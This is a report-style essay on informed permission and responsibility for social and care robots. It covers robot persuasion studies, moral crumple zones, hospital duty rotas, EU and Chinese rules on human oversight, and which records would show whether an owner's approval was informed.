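A clear permission request works only if an informed owner can decide for herself. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that she can when the robot is a social one, which uses its face, voice and gestures to make people respond to it much as they would to a living thing. Part of that response seems to be innate, since even infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's. Someone may therefore find it hard to refuse a robot even when they know it has no feelings.

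Robots have had a surprising amount of influence over people in experiments. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that suited their cultural background. Another got people to share intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". Robots have also led people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn in a simulated evacuation.

People may also misjudge what they are agreeing to because a robot's body gives a false impression of its abilities. A robot that closes its eyes may still be watching through a camera elsewhere. Another may be able to hand something over but not take it back. If the tablet robot were built like that, the owner's "no" would be useless once her husband was holding the tablet, and her request screen ought to include a warning about this.

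These experiments show that robots can influence people, but not that people are unable to refuse. Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often design such studies to exaggerate the effect. Spending 30% longer on a favour is also far from losing the ability to decide, and a charming human colleague might persuade people to do the same.

The worry is more serious for consent to living with a robot than for consent to a single action. The owner can check the name on a pill box regardless of the robot's facial expression, but she can't easily predict how attached her husband will be to the robot after a year. In 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic conversations, and users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. Few of them could have known about that risk when they signed up.

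A cautious designer could present permission requests in plain text, without a smile, a hopeful voice or a disappointed pause after a "no". Researchers could test whether this matters by showing people the same requests, some of them wrong, with and without a friendly face, and comparing how many of the wrong ones people refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a nearby person who had little control over it. She named this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

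One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and they made things worse by acting on that belief. Much of the early blame went to them, although the panel had kept them from understanding what they were controlling. A robot's owner would be in the same position if her app displayed "tablet delivered" whenever the robot finished its delivery routine, even if it had carried the wrong tablet.

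Sometimes the person nearby has done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had done too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's only job was to monitor the car and brake if necessary. But people predictably do that job badly, and Uber, which assigned it, could have changed it.

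Care gets worse when nobody is personally responsible for a robot, though Elish's argument might suggest that nobody should be. If any of six nurses may answer the robot's questions about a patient, each can assume that another has checked the box. A nurse who is solely responsible for that patient's medicine has a reason to look, and the family knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. An injured patient who is told that "the system" made a mistake may never find out what happened.

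Both points can be right, because the nurse can be answerable without being to blame. She explains what she saw, reports the error and makes sure the patient gets treatment. The hospital or the maker pays, since a nurse is unlikely to be able to. EU product liability law already does something similar. If a defect in a product injures someone, a third person's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The husband would still have to show that the robot was defective.

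If managers don't distinguish between the two, patients can suffer as well as staff. In the earlier calculation, asking about a tablet saved an average of 9.6 minutes and lost 3. Suppose a nurse starts from the same figures, but her manager has just disciplined a colleague for approving a wrong tablet. She now catches every mistake, but to be safe she also refuses 30% of the good requests. Asking then saves 12 minutes but loses 12.8, so her patients would do slightly better if the robot never asked.

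### Dividing responsibility on a ward

Hospital staff face this problem in everyday work, even when nothing has gone badly wrong. For *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023), Tornbjerg Eriksen followed, observed and interviewed service staff who worked with mobile robots at three Danish hospitals. Hospitals buy such robots to save staff time, but in this study unrealistic expectations and extra work for staff made this harder. Tornbjerg Eriksen concluded that a clear division of responsibility for the robots was crucial, along with suitable buildings and dedicated support staff.

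The dissertation's English summary describes this division as one among the human staff, while the Danish summary describes it as one between the staff and the robots. A hospital can divide *tasks* between a porter and a robot, so that the robot takes the laundry down and the porter unloads it. But a robot can't explain itself to a family or lose its job, so if it leaves the laundry in front of a fire door, a person still has to be answerable. The English version is therefore more useful for deciding who is responsible.

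A sensible division would give each person responsibility for what they can control. For a robot that carries medicine, it might look like this:

- The pharmacist answers for what is in the box and on the label.
- The nurse on duty answers the robot's requests about her own patients, and nobody else's.
- A support technician answers for sensors, maps and updates, and takes the robot out of service if it keeps making errors.
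- The ward manager answers for how often the robot asks, and for giving nurses the time to reply.

The last item is easy to forget, but without it a manager could set the robot to ask permission for everything, leave the rota unchanged and blame whichever nurse tapped "yes".

Dividing responsibility is harder when the robot and the person move together. Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues (2021), in *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority*, point out that a robot helping someone move about forms a single system with that person, raising the question of who has overall control in each situation. If a robot takes a patient's leaning forward as a sign that she wants to stand, and she falls, it may be unclear whether she gave an order. Her answer to a spoken "Are you ready to stand?" would settle this better than any later investigation.

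### What the law requires of makers and users

European and Chinese rules will soon require some kinds of human control, but none of the three sets of rules below applied to a robot like this one on 5 December 2026.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help those people stay aware that they may come to rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, a hospital or other organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone who uses a robot privately at home has no such duty.

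The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which could include software that assigns jobs to workers based on their behaviour. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament, the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

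The amendment also narrowed the rules on which AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that serves only convenience or automation doesn't count as a safety component, but software does count if its failure would endanger someone's health. By that test, the part of the robot that decides when to draw the curtains is probably exempt, while the part that picks the tablet is not. (The product must also be of a kind that needs an outside safety assessment.)

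A third change, which matters more for robots, is that Article 14 will no longer apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only because it is a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising makers' obligations rather than removing them, but warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

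The amendment lists what the Commission has to carry over, including makers' duties on human oversight, log keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 isn't on the list. So a hospital with such a robot might have no duty under these rules to put a trained person with real authority in charge of it, although it would still have to follow general workplace safety law.

The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive that already requires an emergency stop on most machines. Where relevant, it requires a supervisory function on autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that travel and work without an operator constantly involved. The function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, alert them to danger, and let them stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. It may not allow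 the supervisor to do anything else, and the machine must not be able to run while the function is inactive.

A hospital delivery robot fits this description well. For a home robot, a lot depends on how authorities interpret "where relevant". If the robot picked up the wrong box, the owner could use the supervisory function to stop it, but not to send it back for the other box. The function can also be active while the supervisor is asleep, so the rule can't ensure that anyone is watching the robot.

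China's rules are at a much earlier stage. The industry ministry announced on 2 December that it wants to create a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to the Xinhua article *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026). The public can comment on this plan from 3 to 9 December. The standard has an outline but no final text.

Under the outline, robots would need users' informed authorisation to handle their data, and users would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. The second rule would make a permission request a legal requirement. The outline, as reported, doesn't define "intimate", so it's unclear whether the rule covers washing people or lifting them out of a chair. If it does, someone who needs help ten times a day may soon be confirming by habit.

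The proposal covers control in much less detail. A main worry is emotional dependence, as the headline of The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) suggests. Users would get a single switch that turns off the robot's emotional mode, but the reports mention no general right to stop or overrule what it does. A robot with its emotional mode off could still deliver the wrong box. The ministry may deal with stopping in another standard. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that this is one of nine planned standards and that another covers mechanical safety.

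| Rules | When they apply | What makers must do | What users must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Build systems that people can understand, overrule and stop safely | Organisations must put trained people with authority in charge; private users have no such duty |
| EU Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | 20 January 2027 | Let a supervisor see what the machine is doing, and stop, start or move it to safety | The rule itself puts no duty on private owners |
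| China's planned ethics standard | No date yet | Ask before intimate contact, get consent for data, provide an off switch for emotional mode | Operators would have duties; private users would only have to confirm intimate contact if they want it |

These rules cover some of the conditions for blame better than others. Articles 14 and 26 deal with understanding, authority and the means to refuse. Neither limits how many requests a nurse must answer in an hour, or protects her if her manager thinks she refuses too often. Makers must also help users stay aware of the risk of over-reliance. A company might try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual, but an owner who taps "yes" in half a second without reading the request would not read the warning either.

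### What the records would have to show

After an accident, an investigator needs to know whether an approval was informed. A log entry that reads "09:00:12, approved by user" proves only that someone tapped a button. This kind of record is also the most likely to leave the owner in the "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little control over, because it records her approval but not the conditions under which she gave it.

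A more useful record would include

- the exact words and pictures on the screen, and which answers it offered
- what the robot had detected, and how sure it was
- who answered, which might have been the daughter or a remote operator
- when the request appeared and when the answer came
- how many other requests that person had received that day, and how many they had refused
- the robot's settings at the time, and who had chosen them
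- what the robot then did, so that an investigator can compare it with the request.

Response time can rule out an informed approval but can't prove one. The request about the husband's tablet earlier in this report was 41 words long, and most adults would need about ten seconds to read it. If the owner answered in half a second, she didn't read it that morning. If she answered after 12 seconds, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else. Someone who sees the same wording every day can skim it safely as long as she looks at the part that changes, so the designer should put that part, the name on the label, at the top of the request.

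Occasional test requests that the owner should refuse give better evidence, because the log records how often she catches a mistake. A few tests give only a rough estimate, however. If she catches four out of five, her true rate could be from about 28% to 99%. If she catches 40 out of 50, it is probably between 66% and 90%, but 50 tests take nearly a year at one a week.

For an override, the log should record when the robot began the wrong action, sent an alert, received the command to stop and reached a safe state. An investigator can compare these times with when the harm occurred to see whether anyone could have prevented it. The log should also include mistakes that nobody stopped. If owners missed 30 out of 40 mistakes, it would be hard for the maker to blame the next miss on one owner's carelessness.

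The robot's log can't show that a nurse was afraid to refuse a request, or that the rota gave her five seconds for each one. To establish this, an investigator would need the rota, the ward's record of how managers responded to earlier refusals, and interviews with staff who have no reason to fear answering honestly.

The law requires only part of this. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Neither law specifically requires a robot to save what the person saw before giving permission. In China, one of the other planned standards covers data recording, and Stan reports that each humanoid would carry a tamper-proof identifier so authorities can trace an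 ethics incident to whoever is responsible, such as the robot's maker or operator. The identifier wouldn't show whether the owner understood a question.

Detailed logs are intrusive because they reveal when the husband takes his medicine and when his wife is asleep. The robot could store them in the home, delete them after a fixed period and release them only after an accident. The owner should also have her own copy. Otherwise, the maker could show that she gave permission but leave out the fourteen requests that came before it.
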